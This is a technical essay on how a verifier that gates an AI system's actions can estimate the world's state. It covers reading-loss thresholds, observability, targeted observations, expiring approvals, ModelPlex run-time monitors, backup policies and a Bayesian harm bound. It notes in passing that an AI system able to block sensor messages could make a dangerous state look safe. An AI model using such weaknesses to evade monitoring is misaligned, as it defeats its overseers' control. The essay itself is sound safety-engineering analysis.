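Each missed reading multiplies the variance by about 4. If a reading arrives with probability p, the chance of missing one more is 1 − p, so each additional miss contributes about 4(1 − p) times as much to the expected variance as the one before. If this factor is below 1, the expected variance stays finite. At p = 0.7 the factor is 1.2, so the contributions keep growing and the expected variance has no limit.

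| Readings just missed in a row | Probability | Forecast variance | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 21% | 19 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 76 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 305 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 5 million | 21 |

Seven in ten forecasts are nearly as good as they would be if no readings were missing. A 1,000-step test would usually contain no run of missed readings much longer than five, so its average error would look acceptable. The expectation is infinite only because of longer gaps, which are too rare to appear in such a test.

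Error grows exponentially with the length of a gap between readings, so a long gap adds far more error than a short one saves. Random readings therefore lead to much larger errors than regular ones at the same average rate. Two gaps of five steps each end with a variance of about 1,364. A gap of one step and another of nine use the same number of readings, but the longer one ends with a variance of about 350,000. If each step has a one-in-five chance of a reading, the expected variance eventually grows about 3.2-fold at every step. About one forecast in nine then comes more than ten steps after the last reading, with a standard deviation above 2,000.

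A system above the threshold can still be unsafe. At p = 0.76 the average variance is finite but close to 90, compared with 18.5 at p = 0.8 and 6.6 at p = 0.9. Even at p = 0.9, one forecast in 100,000 follows five or more missed readings in a row. A verifier that accepts a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 therefore has to allow for four misses in a row, after which the standard deviation is about 35.

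Mo and Sinopoli show that p must exceed 1 − 1/|λ|^(2q) to keep the expected qth power of the error variance finite. With a = 2, that threshold is 15/16 for q = 2 and 63/64 for q = 3. Higher powers weight large errors more heavily, so a safety case that gives more weight to extreme errors needs more reliable readings.

More frequent attempts can make up for an unreliable sensor. If errors double once a day, a sensor that attempts one reading a day needs a success rate above 75 per cent. The threshold falls to 29 per cent with an attempt every six hours, and to 5.6 per cent with an attempt every hour. In each case this is roughly one successful reading a day, or slightly more.

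These figures assume that losses are independent, but real losses tend to come in runs. Whether the expected variance stays bounded then depends on how quickly outages end. Suppose a sensor that has missed one reading has an 80 per cent chance of missing the next, but failures begin so seldom that 98 per cent of all readings arrive. The product is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so the expected variance still has no limit, which a designer could not tell from the overall success rate.

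When a reading fails to arrive, the estimator can detect the gap and, unlike a diverging filter, increases its calculated variance accordingly. A verifier can therefore stop approving actions after a set number of missed readings and hand over to a backup policy.

### When fixed timing hides part of the state

Suppose a system has two variables, u and z. Each step multiplies u by 2 and z by −2, so the eigenvalues are 2 and −2. A single sensor measures the sum of the two variables. Its successive readings are u + z, 2(u − z), 4(u + z), and so on, where u and z are the starting values. The readings alternately give the sum and the difference of the starting values, so any two successive readings determine the whole state.

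If the sensor reports only at every second step, the estimator gets no information about the difference, and the error in its estimate of the difference grows without limit. Reporting at every third step avoids this because the reports alternate between even and odd steps, so in this case observing less often gives a better estimate.

Random losses cause a milder version of the same problem. The estimator needs an odd-numbered reading to recover the difference, and if it misses one, the next comes two steps later, when the error variance has grown 16-fold instead of 4-fold. The expected variance stays finite only if 16(1 − p) is below 1, which raises the critical probability from 3/4 to 15/16. Mo and Sinopoli's formula gives the same value. It gives 7/8 for a similar pattern that repeats every three steps, and 3/4 again for one that never repeats exactly.

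Park and Sahai call such repeating patterns *eigenvalue cycles* and found a simple way to break them. If the underlying system runs in continuous time, the sensor can take its readings at slightly random times. The pattern then almost never repeats, and the critical probability returns to 3/4. The estimator has to know when each reading was taken, but the sensor needs no extra computing power. A factory inspector who always arrives at noon has the same problem as a sensor on a fixed schedule, and can also solve it by varying the arrival time slightly at random.

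Another solution is for a more capable sensor to run its own filter and send its latest estimate of the whole state instead of the raw reading. Any message that arrives then makes up for the ones that were lost.

### What silence from a sensor means

In *event-triggered* observation, a sensor measures continuously but sends a message only when a reading adds new information. In a common design, the sensor has a copy of the estimator's forecast and transmits when its reading differs from that forecast by more than a threshold δ. If δ is 10 units and the forecast error doubles at every step, an error of 1 unit triggers a message after four steps, and an error of 0.1 units after seven. The sensor therefore sends fewer messages when the forecast is good. This reduces communication but not the number of measurements, so it doesn't help when measurements are scarce, as with a satellite that passes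 overhead twice a day.

As long as the sensor works, silence then means that its reading is within δ of the forecast. An estimator can treat this as a rough measurement and keep its uncertainty from growing. But a failed sensor is also silent. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the sensor has already failed, and that a working sensor stays silent at half of all steps, independently each time. A working sensor would produce ten silent steps in a row only once in 1,024 tries. After ten silent steps, the sensor is therefore about as likely to have failed as to be working. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators didn't realize that their alarm system had stalled, and they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was normal.

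The usual safeguard is a *heartbeat*, a message that the sensor sends at fixed intervals even when it has nothing to report, so that a missing message serves as a warning. The heartbeat has to pass through every component that a real message would use. FirstEnergy's technicians saw all the expected processes running on the restarted server, but they could not tell from this whether alarms were reaching the control room. A verifier also has to rule out interference, because if an AI system could block the sensor's messages, a dangerous state would look the same as one with nothing to report.

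### Where the assumptions fail

Most of the nonlinear results assume a fixed, noise-free system. In Kawan, Matveev and Pogromsky's version, both ends of the link have the system's exact rules, the sensor measures the complete state, and the state stays within a known, bounded region. Hafstein and Kawan cite Savkin's result that if noise affects the system, the data rate required for an arbitrarily small error becomes infinite. This happens because the number of bits needed to describe each new disturbance grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks to zero, as the interval calculation shows. This is acceptable for a verifier, which only needs to keep its error below some tolerance.

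The linear results have the opposite weakness. They allow for noise but let errors grow without limit, which is impossible in a bounded system. For the weather, falling below the critical probability would mean the forecast is too often no better than a guess based on the time of year.

An open-ended environment breaks the assumption of fixed rules. When somebody installs a new service on a computer network, the state gains variables that the old sensors don't measure and the old model doesn't contain. When a company or another AI agent changes its strategy, the rules change, and past behaviour may be a poor guide to how fast errors will grow. Without a fixed set of states and rules, the entropies have no definite value.

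Minimum requirements calculated for one part of the world can rule out a sensing plan for the whole. Adding an unstable variable can only increase the sum in the data-rate theorem, and Mo and Sinopoli proved that the critical probability of a whole system is never lower than that of any of its separate blocks. A sensing plan that is inadequate for a part that engineers understand well, such as the flows in a power grid, is therefore also inadequate for the grid together with the people and software that act on it. A plan that meets the minimum requirements for the flows may still be far too slow for the people and software.

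## How much of the world must be observed

No observing system can measure every variable in a large world model, but it doesn't need to. Whether a variable needs its own sensor depends on whether its errors grow or shrink by themselves, and on whether it affects anything a sensor already measures.

### Observability and detectability

Take a system with two variables,

u(t+1) = 0.5 u(t) + c z(t),

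z(t+1) = b z(t),

and a sensor that reads only u. If c = 1, two exact readings in a row determine the whole state. The first gives u, and subtracting half of it from the second gives z. The system is therefore observable.

If c = 0, z never affects u, so no number of readings will reveal it. Any error in z is then multiplied by b at each step. After ten steps, about a thousandth of the error is left if b = 0.5, but it is about a thousand times larger if b = 2. A system is *detectable* if every error that the readings cannot reveal dies out by itself. With c = 0, the system is detectable for b = 0.5 but not for b = 2, nor for b = 1, because the error then stays the same size.

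Engineers can check whether a linear system is observable without simulating it. For a system with n variables, they stack the matrices H, HM, HM² and so on up to HM^(n−1). The system is observable exactly when the stacked matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent. Here the rows are (1, 0) and (0.5, c), which are independent unless c is zero. To check detectability, they stack M − λI on top of H for each eigenvalue λ of M whose magnitude is 1 or more. The system is detectable exactly when all of these stacked matrices have rank n.

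The biased pressure gauge from an earlier section fails both tests. If the pressure and the bias are constant and the gauge reads their sum, every row of the first matrix is (1, 1), so its rank is 1. A second gauge without a bias adds the row (1, 0) and raises the rank to 2.

Passing a test for observability or detectability doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. With c = 0.01 the two-variable system is still observable, but if the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, an estimate of z from two readings has an error of about 11. Estimates can be just as poor in a detectable system, because disturbances keep adding new errors. If each step adds a variance of 1 to an unobserved z, its variance settles at 1/(1 − b²), which is 1.3 for b = 0.5 but 50 for b = 0.99.

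The tests also apply only to the system as M describes it, so none of them can reveal a variable that M omits. The verifier has to test the system as it will be after the proposed action. A room with a working thermostat stays close to its set temperature, so a verifier could do without a thermometer there, unless the proposed action is to switch off the thermostat.

### Correcting a variable that no sensor measures

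As in the oil-tank example, a reading of one variable can also correct another if their errors are correlated. Suppose the forecast errors of u and z each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and a sensor reads u with an error variance of R. Kalman's formula then leaves z with a variance of

1 − ρ²/(1 + R).

With a sensor error variance of R = 0.1, measuring u cuts the variance of z from 1 to 0.26 if the two have a correlation of 0.9, but only to 0.92 if the correlation is 0.3. A better sensor would hardly help, because even a perfect reading of u would leave variances of 0.19 and 0.91.

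The correlation normally comes from the model, so it can be wrong. Suppose the model gives 0.9 and the true figure is 0.3. The filter multiplies the innovation in u by 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, and adds the result to z. The actual variance of z is then

1 − 2 × 0.82 × 0.3 + 0.82² × 1.1 ≈ 1.25.

The reading has made the estimate of z worse, even though the filter's calculated variance has fallen to 0.26. In general, the correction helps only if the true correlation is more than half the assumed one.

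The innovation test would not catch this mistake at the time, because the expected variance of the innovation in u is 1.1 whatever the correlation. The mistake becomes visible only if z later affects something that a sensor measures. Until then, a verifier would accept an estimate of z that looks precise but has not been checked.

### Recovering a chaotic system from one coordinate

Observing one variable can also correct a hidden one through the model's equations, without any assumed correlation between them. Law, Shukla and Stuart (2012), in *Analysis of the 3DVAR Filter for the Partially Observed Lorenz '63 Model*, studied this in Lorenz's three-equation system, observing only the first coordinate, x. They used 3D-Var, a simple filter that uses the same error covariance at every correction, and set the correlations to zero, so each reading changed only the estimate of x.

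The other two coordinates, y and z, recover anyway. Suppose the estimator has x exactly. With the usual parameters, the errors in y and z then obey

de_y/dt = −e_y − x e_z,

de_z/dt = x e_y − (8/3) e_z.

The full system is chaotic, but once x is known, errors in y and z shrink to zero. The terms with x move error between y and z without changing e_y² + e_z². The remaining terms shrink both errors, so the combined error falls at least as fast as exp(−t).

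Real readings are noisy and come at intervals. Law, Shukla and Stuart proved that the average squared error still falls to a level set by the noise, as long as the readings are frequent enough and the filter gives them enough weight. In one simulation, the error fell from about 10 units to roughly 1 unit, the size of the sensor noise.

The choice of coordinate matters, though. Lorenz's equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so every path has a mirror image with identical values of z. Measurements of z alone cannot distinguish the two. Researchers still test filters on such cases. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) includes sensors that measure only the square of a variable, which hides its sign.

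### Directions in which errors grow

In larger systems, errors usually grow in far fewer directions than there are variables. *Data assimilation for chaotic dynamics* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2020) cites an atmospheric model with about 100,000 variables in which errors grew or stayed the same size in only 24 directions. A direction here is a particular combination of changes in many variables, and these 24 span the *unstable-neutral subspace*. In 2004 Trevisan and Uboldi proposed a method, now known as *assimilation in the unstable subspace*, that corrects the forecast only within this subspace.

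Bocquet, Gurumoorthy and colleagues later proved why this can work for linear systems with a perfect model, in *Degenerate Kalman filter error covariances and their convergence onto the unstable subspace* (2016). A reading never increases a Kalman filter's error covariance, so the covariance can't exceed what it would be with no readings. In a direction where errors shrink, that limit falls exponentially to zero. After a long time, all the remaining uncertainty therefore lies in the growing and neutral directions. If the initial covariance includes all of these directions, and the readings constrain them well enough, the final covariance doesn't depend on the initial one.

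A few well-placed sensors can therefore be enough. They can even be fewer than the growing and neutral directions, because successive readings from one sensor can constrain several directions. Lorenz's three-equation system has one growing and one neutral direction, and a single sensor on x is enough to constrain both.

The size of the subspace also affects how much computing is needed. Carrassi and colleagues ran an ensemble Kalman filter on a nonlinear atmospheric model with 20 variables and four growing or neutral directions. The error fell sharply once the ensemble had five members, enough to give four independent differences between them, and adding more members did not reduce it further. Their tests suggest that the number of particles a particle filter needs also depends on the growing and neutral directions. They found no benefit in discarding readings of the shrinking directions,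 although three other studies reported that discarding them made the particle weights less likely to collapse.

Directions in which errors shrink slowly can also increase the number of ensemble members a filter needs. When Carrassi and colleagues coupled the small atmosphere to an ocean, the model had 36 variables and six growing or neutral directions. In ten more directions, errors would take at least 139 days to halve. The filter kept improving until it had about 15 members, rather than the seven expected from counting only the growing and neutral directions.

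Model error makes these directions even more important. Carrassi and colleagues describe a test on a linearised, ten-variable version of Lorenz 96, with random noise of variance 1 added at every step. Errors in the fifth direction shrank on average but sometimes grew in bursts. Without observations, the error variance averaged about 800 in that direction and about 28 in the sixth. Some of this error also spreads into the directions the filter corrects, and a filter that ignores this underestimates its error.

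How much model error matters depends on the system. *Four-dimensional variational assimilation in the unstable subspace* (2009) notes that it did not severely affect Trevisan and Uboldi's method in the model they used. A verifier can't assume the same of its own world model, so it would be safer to treat directions in which errors shrink slowly as if errors grew in them.

### Fixed and adaptive sensors in Lorenz 96

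Lorenz 96 is a convenient system for testing how many observations are enough. Law, Sanz-Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Filter Accuracy For the Lorenz 96 Model*, used a version with 60 variables in a ring and 19 growing directions. The j-th variable changes at the rate

du_j/dt = u_(j−1) (u_(j+1) − u_(j−2)) − u_j + 8.

They first proved that a fixed set of sensors on two out of every three variables is enough if readings are frequent and have little noise. To see why, suppose sensors measure variables 1, 2, 4, 5 and so on. The product in the equation for variable 3 then contains only variables 1, 2 and 4, which all have sensors. If their values are exact, the error in variable 3 obeys de/dt = −e and decays to zero.

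Simulations showed that fewer fixed sensors can be enough. The researchers then tried adaptive observation, in which the sensors at each step measure the state along the few directions in which errors will grow most by the next reading. If the matrix L turns a small error e now into the resulting error at the next reading, that later error has squared size eᵀLᵀLe. The directions of greatest growth are therefore the eigenvectors of LᵀL with the largest eigenvalues.

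The next table gives the typical error per variable. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

| What the sensors measure | 3D-Var | Extended Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 variables | 0.013 | 0.0009 |
| 40 fixed variables | 0.011 | – |
| 36 fixed variables | 0.019 | – |
| 24 fixed variables | 0.057 | 0.001 to 0.003 |
| 9 adaptive directions | 0.014 | – |
| 7 adaptive directions | 0.225 | 0.0013 |
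| 5 adaptive directions | – | 0.284 |

3D-Var worked reliably with 36 fixed sensors, which covered 60 per cent of the variables, but with 24 its error repeatedly jumped to large values. The extended Kalman filter worked with 24 because it updates its error correlations at every step. Choosing the observed directions adaptively reduced the number needed to nine for 3D-Var and to six or seven for the extended Kalman filter, or 10 to 15 per cent of the number of variables. Both filters lost track of the system with slightly fewer directions.

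These numbers are below the 19 directions in which errors grow, probably because the measured directions change from one reading to the next and so cover many more directions over time. But when Law and colleagues limited the filter's covariance, and therefore its corrections, to fewer directions than errors grow in, the estimate never converged, even with sensors on all 60 variables.

The comparison understates how much measurement the nine adaptive readings could require. Each reading is a weighted sum of all 60 variables, with new weights every time. A real instrument usually measures one place, so a single reading could take 60 instruments. Choosing the weights also requires an accurate model and an estimate that is already close to the truth. Law and colleagues say the method may not be practical for systems as large as those in meteorology.

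### Targeted weather observations

Weather services have tried a cruder version of adaptive observation for decades. According to *Targeted Observations Project*, a history by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, aircraft began collecting data on hurricanes in 1947. In 1982 NOAA started research flights over the poorly observed regions around tropical cyclones to improve computer forecasts. The aircraft release *dropsondes*, instrument packages that take measurements as they fall.

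Forecasters can use an adjoint model or an ensemble to choose where to take an extra reading, according to the Glossary of Meteorology's entry on *adaptive observations*. Both methods estimate where an error in the starting state would degrade the forecast most, which may not be where the present error is largest. Suppose one variable has an error variance of 4 and its errors halve every day, while another has a variance of 1 and its errors double. After three days the first variance is about 0.06 and the second is 64, so the extra reading should go to the second variable.

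Simulations suggested that targeting observations would be very effective. In one simulation that Carrassi and colleagues review, adding a single observation at each analysis greatly improved the estimate when the observation was made where errors were growing fastest. It helped much less when the location was fixed or random.

The gains in the field were smaller. *A Review of Targeted Observations* (Majumdar, 2016) covers the campaigns and experiments of an international research programme that ran from 2005 to 2014. Outside the tropics, targeted observations reduced forecast errors by less than 10 per cent on average. They usually improved forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks. The results varied with the cases chosen, the forecasting system and how researchers scored the forecasts.

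Much of the gap probably arises because the simulations added readings to a sparse network and used a simple filter. A real dropsonde joins millions of other readings, which already constrain most of the growing directions. In ECMWF's denial experiments, removing even a whole class of instruments reduced forecast skill by only about six hours, which supports this explanation. The explanation would also account for the larger benefit to cyclone forecasts, because storms over the open ocean have few conventional observations around them.

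Planners also have to send an aircraft before they know exactly how the weather will develop, and they choose its route with an imperfect model. The simulations normally use the same model to create the "real" weather and to forecast it, so the calculated directions of error growth are nearly right. The real atmosphere probably has far more directions in which errors grow than the simulated atmospheres do, and a few flights can sample only a small part of them.

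Chance may explain some of the variation between studies. Suppose an extra reading reduces the typical error of an estimate by 10 per cent, and all the errors are Gaussian with known variances. The reading will still make the estimate worse in about 42 per cent of individual cases, because its own error pushes the estimate away from the true value. In a campaign of 20 independent cases, there is an 18 per cent chance that more than half of the estimates get worse. Researchers therefore need many cases to measure a gain of this size, and research flights are expensive.

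A verifier's sensors may be more like the sparse networks in the simulations than the global weather network. If so, an extra reading in the right place could help a verifier much more than it helped the weather services. But the verifier would have to use its own world model to choose that place, and an error in the model could lead it to put the sensor in the wrong place.

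## Checking an action against an uncertain state until the next observation

A verifier has only a range of states that fit the readings so far, not the exact state of the world. It can approve an action if, starting from any state in that range, the action stays safe until the next usable observation is due, and long enough after that for the backup policy to take hold if the observation shows a problem or never comes.

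Count time from the last reading. Let T be the time until the next reading, L its latency and B the time the backup policy needs to take hold. Write X for the set of states consistent with the evidence. The approval condition is then:

for every state in X, and every disturbance the model allows, the system stays safe up to time T + L + B,

with the action in force until T + L and the backup policy after that. By the end, the system must also be in a condition that the backup policy can maintain, such as a car at a standstill.

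Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can stop it in 25 metres. A sensor measures the distance every half second, with an error of at most 1 metre and negligible latency. The car travels 10 metres between readings, so the verifier can approve driving on until the next one only if the measured distance exceeds 10 + 25 + 1 = 36 metres. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, discuss a simpler rule, that a car should stay at least a foot away from others. This is a sensible goal but a poor test to use while driving, because a collision may be inevitable by the time the car fails it.

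### Sets of possible states

A Kalman filter doesn't supply the set X, because its bell curve gives every state some probability. In 1968 the engineer Fred Schweppe proposed *set-based estimation*, which assumes only that each error stays within a fixed limit. The forecast moves the set of possible states through the model and enlarges it to allow for the largest possible disturbance. A reading then removes every state that could not have produced it.

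Suppose the oil tank held between 990 and 1,010 litres last Monday, and the boiler burns between 8 and 12 litres a day. After a week, between 906 and 954 litres are left. A dipstick then reads 900 litres with an error of at most 10, so the level is between 890 and 910. Only levels from 906 to 910 fit both ranges.

If the limits are right, the true level is certainly within that range, regardless of how often errors of each size occur. If the stick had read 890, the two ranges would not have overlapped, and the householder would know that at least one limit was wrong. But a wrong limit can also go unnoticed. If the tank holds 920 litres and the stick reads 15 litres too low, the ranges still overlap, from 906 to 915, so the householder gets no warning that the overlap excludes the true level.

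A probabilistic estimate gives a weaker guarantee about a single case, since the truth lies inside its stated region only with a certain probability, and only if the covariances are right. But it becomes more precise when errors cancel out. Suppose we take 100 readings of a constant level, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 litres. The average has a standard error of 0.25 litres. If we instead use only a limit of 10 litres on each error, each reading gives a range of possible levels, and the 100 ranges typically still overlap across 7 or 8 litres.

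The gap is larger for disturbances. If each of 100 steps can add or subtract up to 1 unit, the set grows by 100 units in each direction. If the disturbances are independent and every value in that range is equally likely, their sum is typically about 6 units in size. The wide set is right if the disturbances could all push the same way, as with a steady model error or an opponent who chooses them.

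Sets are also hard to compute exactly because their shapes quickly become complicated, so Schweppe enclosed them in ellipsoids. An *interval observer* needs even less computation because it tracks only an upper and a lower limit for each variable, but the resulting box doesn't show how the errors in different variables are related. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the square, so after eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as at the start, although the true set has only made one full turn. Designers can reduce this growth by choosing better coordinates.

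A verifier can combine the two approaches by using a confidence region as its set. This is the remedy for probability dilution described earlier, and it leaves a small chance that the true state is outside the region.

### The longest safe interval

The approval condition limits how far apart observations can be. Suppose the error just after a reading is e₀ and doubles every D minutes, and the safety proof holds for errors up to a margin Δ. The estimate from one reading has to remain good enough until the next one has arrived and the backup policy has had time to act on it:

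e₀ × 2^((T + L + B)/D) ≤ Δ.

Solving for T gives

T ≤ D log₂(Δ/e₀) − L − B.

If the error doubles every 10 minutes and the margin is 16 times the initial error, the error reaches the margin after four doublings, or 40 minutes. If latency is 5 minutes and the backup policy needs 15 minutes to take control, readings can be at most 20 minutes apart. After a reading at noon, the next one is due at 12:20 and arrives at 12:25. The backup policy can then be in control by 12:40, when the error reaches the margin.

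| Change | Longest interval |
|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes |
| Half the initial error | 30 minutes |
| Half the margin | 10 minutes |
| Half the latency | 22.5 minutes |
| Half the backup time | 27.5 minutes |
| Half the doubling time | 0 minutes |

In the last row, latency and backup time take up all 20 minutes the margin allows, so even continuous observation would only just be enough. If errors grew any faster, no observation schedule would work, and the designer would need a quicker backup policy, lower latency, a wider margin or better instruments. D has to be the shortest doubling time that could occur in the period ahead, not the average.

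The formula assumes that the next reading arrives. Suppose each reading has an independent one-in-ten chance of going missing. If readings are due every 20 minutes, the verifier has to hand over to the backup policy whenever one is missing, about every 200 minutes. If they are due every 4 minutes, it can wait through four missing readings in a row and hand over only after a fifth, about once in ten months.

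### How risk adds up over many actions

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first action after an observation has a one-in-a-million risk of causing harm, and that the risk doubles with each further action until the next observation. The chance of at least one harmful action can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, whether or not they are independent. For 20 actions without a new observation, the sum is

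(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 524,288)/1,000,000 ≈ 1.05.

A limit above 1 guarantees nothing. If the verifier instead observes the world after every five actions, each group of five adds 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 millionths, so the total for 20 actions is about 0.00012.

| Actions per observation | Sum over 20 actions | Sum over a million actions | Actions before the sum reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
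| 2 | 0.00003 | 1.5 | 6,700 |
| 5 | 0.00012 | 6.2 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 102 | 100 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 52,000 | 13 |

Observation stops the risk per action from growing, but the risk that remains just after each observation still accumulates, as in the (1 − ε)^n bound. An AI system that acts once a second takes a million actions in less than 12 days. By then the summed risk has reached 1, even with an observation before every action. Keeping the sum below 1 per cent over a million actions, with an observation every five actions, would require the risk just after each observation to be about one in 620 million.

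The true probability of harm can be far below the sum. If all the risk comes from a single doubt, such as whether the model's rules have the right form, the actions will probably all be safe or all be harmful, and a million of them may be hardly riskier than one. But if the risks are independent, a sum of 6.2 means a 99.8 per cent chance of at least one harmful action.

### Monitors, backup policies and approvals that expire

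Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring an AI system while it runs and disabling it if there are signs that the world model is inaccurate. Simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they also want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. In their automated car example, the backup has its own smaller safety specification and a world model that makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The weaker assumptions matter because the backup takes over when the main model may have failed. If both models assumed the same grip between tyres and road, both could be wrong on ice.

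Another proposal is to approve an AI system for a limited period. Unless the verifier approves it again by the end, operations stop or move to a safe mode. A proof is easier to produce for a shorter period because it has less of the future to cover. An expiry date also protects against a broken sensor or verifier, because the approval lapses without renewal. The AWS program that overwrote a newer plan had passed a check with no expiry date.

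Dalrymple's original programme thesis for ARIA describes the certificates a verifier would check. A typical certificate states that if some condition holds at time t₀, the probability of some outcome at time t₁ lies within a given range. State estimation is needed to establish that the condition holds at t₀, so the thesis proposes run-time checks on the sensor inputs and state estimates that the certificate relies on. Innovation tests are one such check, with the blind spots described earlier. The thesis also calls for a backup policy that performs the task less well but is safe in a wider variety of situations.

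ARIA's criteria for early applications excluded the hardest estimation problems. A suitable application had to be predictable in principle, "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions", and getting sufficiently detailed measurements could not be its main difficulty. A successful demonstration under those criteria would provide little evidence about whether a gatekeeper could handle a chaotic or poorly observed system.

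In the revised thesis, Ammann describes certifying the main controller, the run-time monitor and the backup controller as one system. With separate proofs, a correct monitor might still hand control to a correct backup controller in a state from which the backup can no longer recover.

How long an approval lasts could also depend on how well the model is known to work in a particular place. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes updating a model's error bounds as an agent collects data, and using those bounds to limit how far ahead the agent plans. In one example, a warehouse robot's model predicts that a shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely used it and has never seen the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange says that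 current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume that the data don't change.

Zou (2026) points out in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a vehicle that detects worsening visibility also has to work out what this means for safe operation. In the interval formula, poor visibility might raise e₀, in which case the verifier would have to shorten its approvals.

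### ModelPlex

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives run-time checks of this kind from a safety proof. It starts with a model that a theorem prover has shown to be safe. The prover then derives arithmetic formulas that a computer evaluates on live readings. As long as the readings satisfy the formulas, the proof applies to the real system as well as to the model.

Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller chooses a flow f between −1 and 1 litre per second, and it runs again after at most ε seconds. If the tank holds x litres and has room for m, the verified model allows only

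f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

so the tank can't overflow before the controller's next run. With m = 100, x = 97 and ε = 5, the limit is 0.6 litres per second.

ModelPlex produces three monitors. The *controller monitor* checks the chosen action against the verified limit. If an unverified controller commands 0.8 litres per second, the monitor discards the command and substitutes a default action proven safe.

The *model monitor* checks whether the change between two successive readings fits the model. If the tank held 90 litres and then took in 0.5 litres per second for 4 seconds, it should hold 92. A reading of 94 differs from this by more than the slack allowed for neglected physics, so the proof may no longer apply, and a fail-safe action takes over.

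The *prediction monitor* allows for a limited difference between model and reality before the next check. If the real inflow can exceed the chosen flow by 0.1 litres per second, the limit on the chosen flow in this example falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The safety guarantee requires a maximum time between checks and a maximum deviation from the model. Mitsch and Platzer accept that no guarantee would be possible if reality could be arbitrarily far from the model.

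*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex, an earlier design that also switches from an unverified controller to a trusted one. Simplex monitors check only whether control decisions are safe, while ModelPlex monitors have their own proofs and also check whether the behavior of the physical surroundings matches the model.

The original method treats readings as exact. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) extend it to sensors whose error is at most Δ. Before deployment, the designer has to prove that the controller's actions are safe for every true value within Δ of the reading. If the water sensor can be wrong by 1 litre, a reading of 97 could mean 98, and the flow limit falls again, from 0.5 to 0.3 litres per second. During operation, the monitor checks a weaker condition, that at least one pair of true values near two successive readings fits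 the model.

Checking each reading only against the previous one can miss a slow drift. Suppose the model has another aircraft flying at a constant speed, and the sensor error is at most 0.1 units. Two readings of the same speed can then differ by up to 0.2. Readings of 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74 pass every check, but the first and last differ by 0.24, so no constant speed could have produced all four.

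Mitsch and Platzer's remedy is a simple form of set-based estimation, which keeps only the speeds that fit every reading so far. The first reading allows speeds from 0.40 to 0.60. The second narrows the range to 0.48 to 0.60, and the third to 0.56 to 0.60. The fourth allows only 0.64 to 0.84, so no speed fits all four readings and the monitor raises the alarm.

Their case studies include trains, road traffic and a robot that avoids collisions, with at most 15 variables in a model. A global weather model has a billion variables, and deriving the formulas gets harder as models grow.

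Later work has focused on getting from a proven model to a running machine. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) produced verified executable programs for the controller and its monitors, and tested them on ordinary commercial robots. The monitors check the remaining assumption, that the physical world behaves like the model, during operation. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes follow-up work that makes this approach more robust and extends it to more kinds of model. *From Timed Automata to Go* also combines proofs with run-time monitoring, particularly for systems that include older, unverified software.

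### Does the alarm come too late?

Mitsch and Platzer agree that the most obvious checks detect trouble only after the harm has happened. If a monitor checks whether the water is below the rim, the tank has overflowed by the time the check fails. A physical system can't stop and undo its last step, as ordinary software sometimes can.

One proposal is that a monitor should detect departures from the model while the system is still safe. The controller monitor does this best because it stops a bad decision before the valve moves. The model monitor detects a departure only after it has had a physical effect. The system is still safe at that point if the prediction monitor approved the previous step, because that check allowed for deviations up to the stated limit. A larger deviation, such as a burst supply pipe, could cause an overflow between two readings.

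This reply works for processes that change gradually and have a safe state within reach. It doesn't help with an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file, because the verifier has to judge the whole risk in advance.

### When nobody knows which model is right

That judgement is harder if several world models fit the evidence but predict different risks. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper limit on the probability of harm in this case. The paper calls each candidate model a theory. Bayes' rule gives each theory τ a probability P(τ | D), proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigned to the data D. Each theory also predicts a probability h(τ) that the proposed action will cause harm.

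Bengio and colleagues choose the theory with the largest product P(τ | D) × h(τ) and use its prediction as the limit. Averaging all the theories' predictions may give a low number even when one plausible theory predicts disaster. Using the highest prediction could let a single far-fetched theory block almost any action.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted risk of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
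| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The average risk is about 0.028, but B has the largest product, so the cautious limit is 0.2. A verifier that accepts risks up to 0.05 would approve the action based on the average but reject it based on the cautious limit.

The proof is short. Write τ* for the true theory and τ_c for the cautious one. Because τ_c has the largest product,

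h(τ_c) ≥ h(τ*) × P(τ* | D)/P(τ_c | D).

Once the true theory is the most probable, the fraction is at least 1, so the cautious prediction is at least as high as the true risk. With enough independent observations from a fixed distribution, the true theory becomes and remains the most probable. This requires a finite or countable list of distinct theories that includes the true one, and the true one must have a prior probability above zero.

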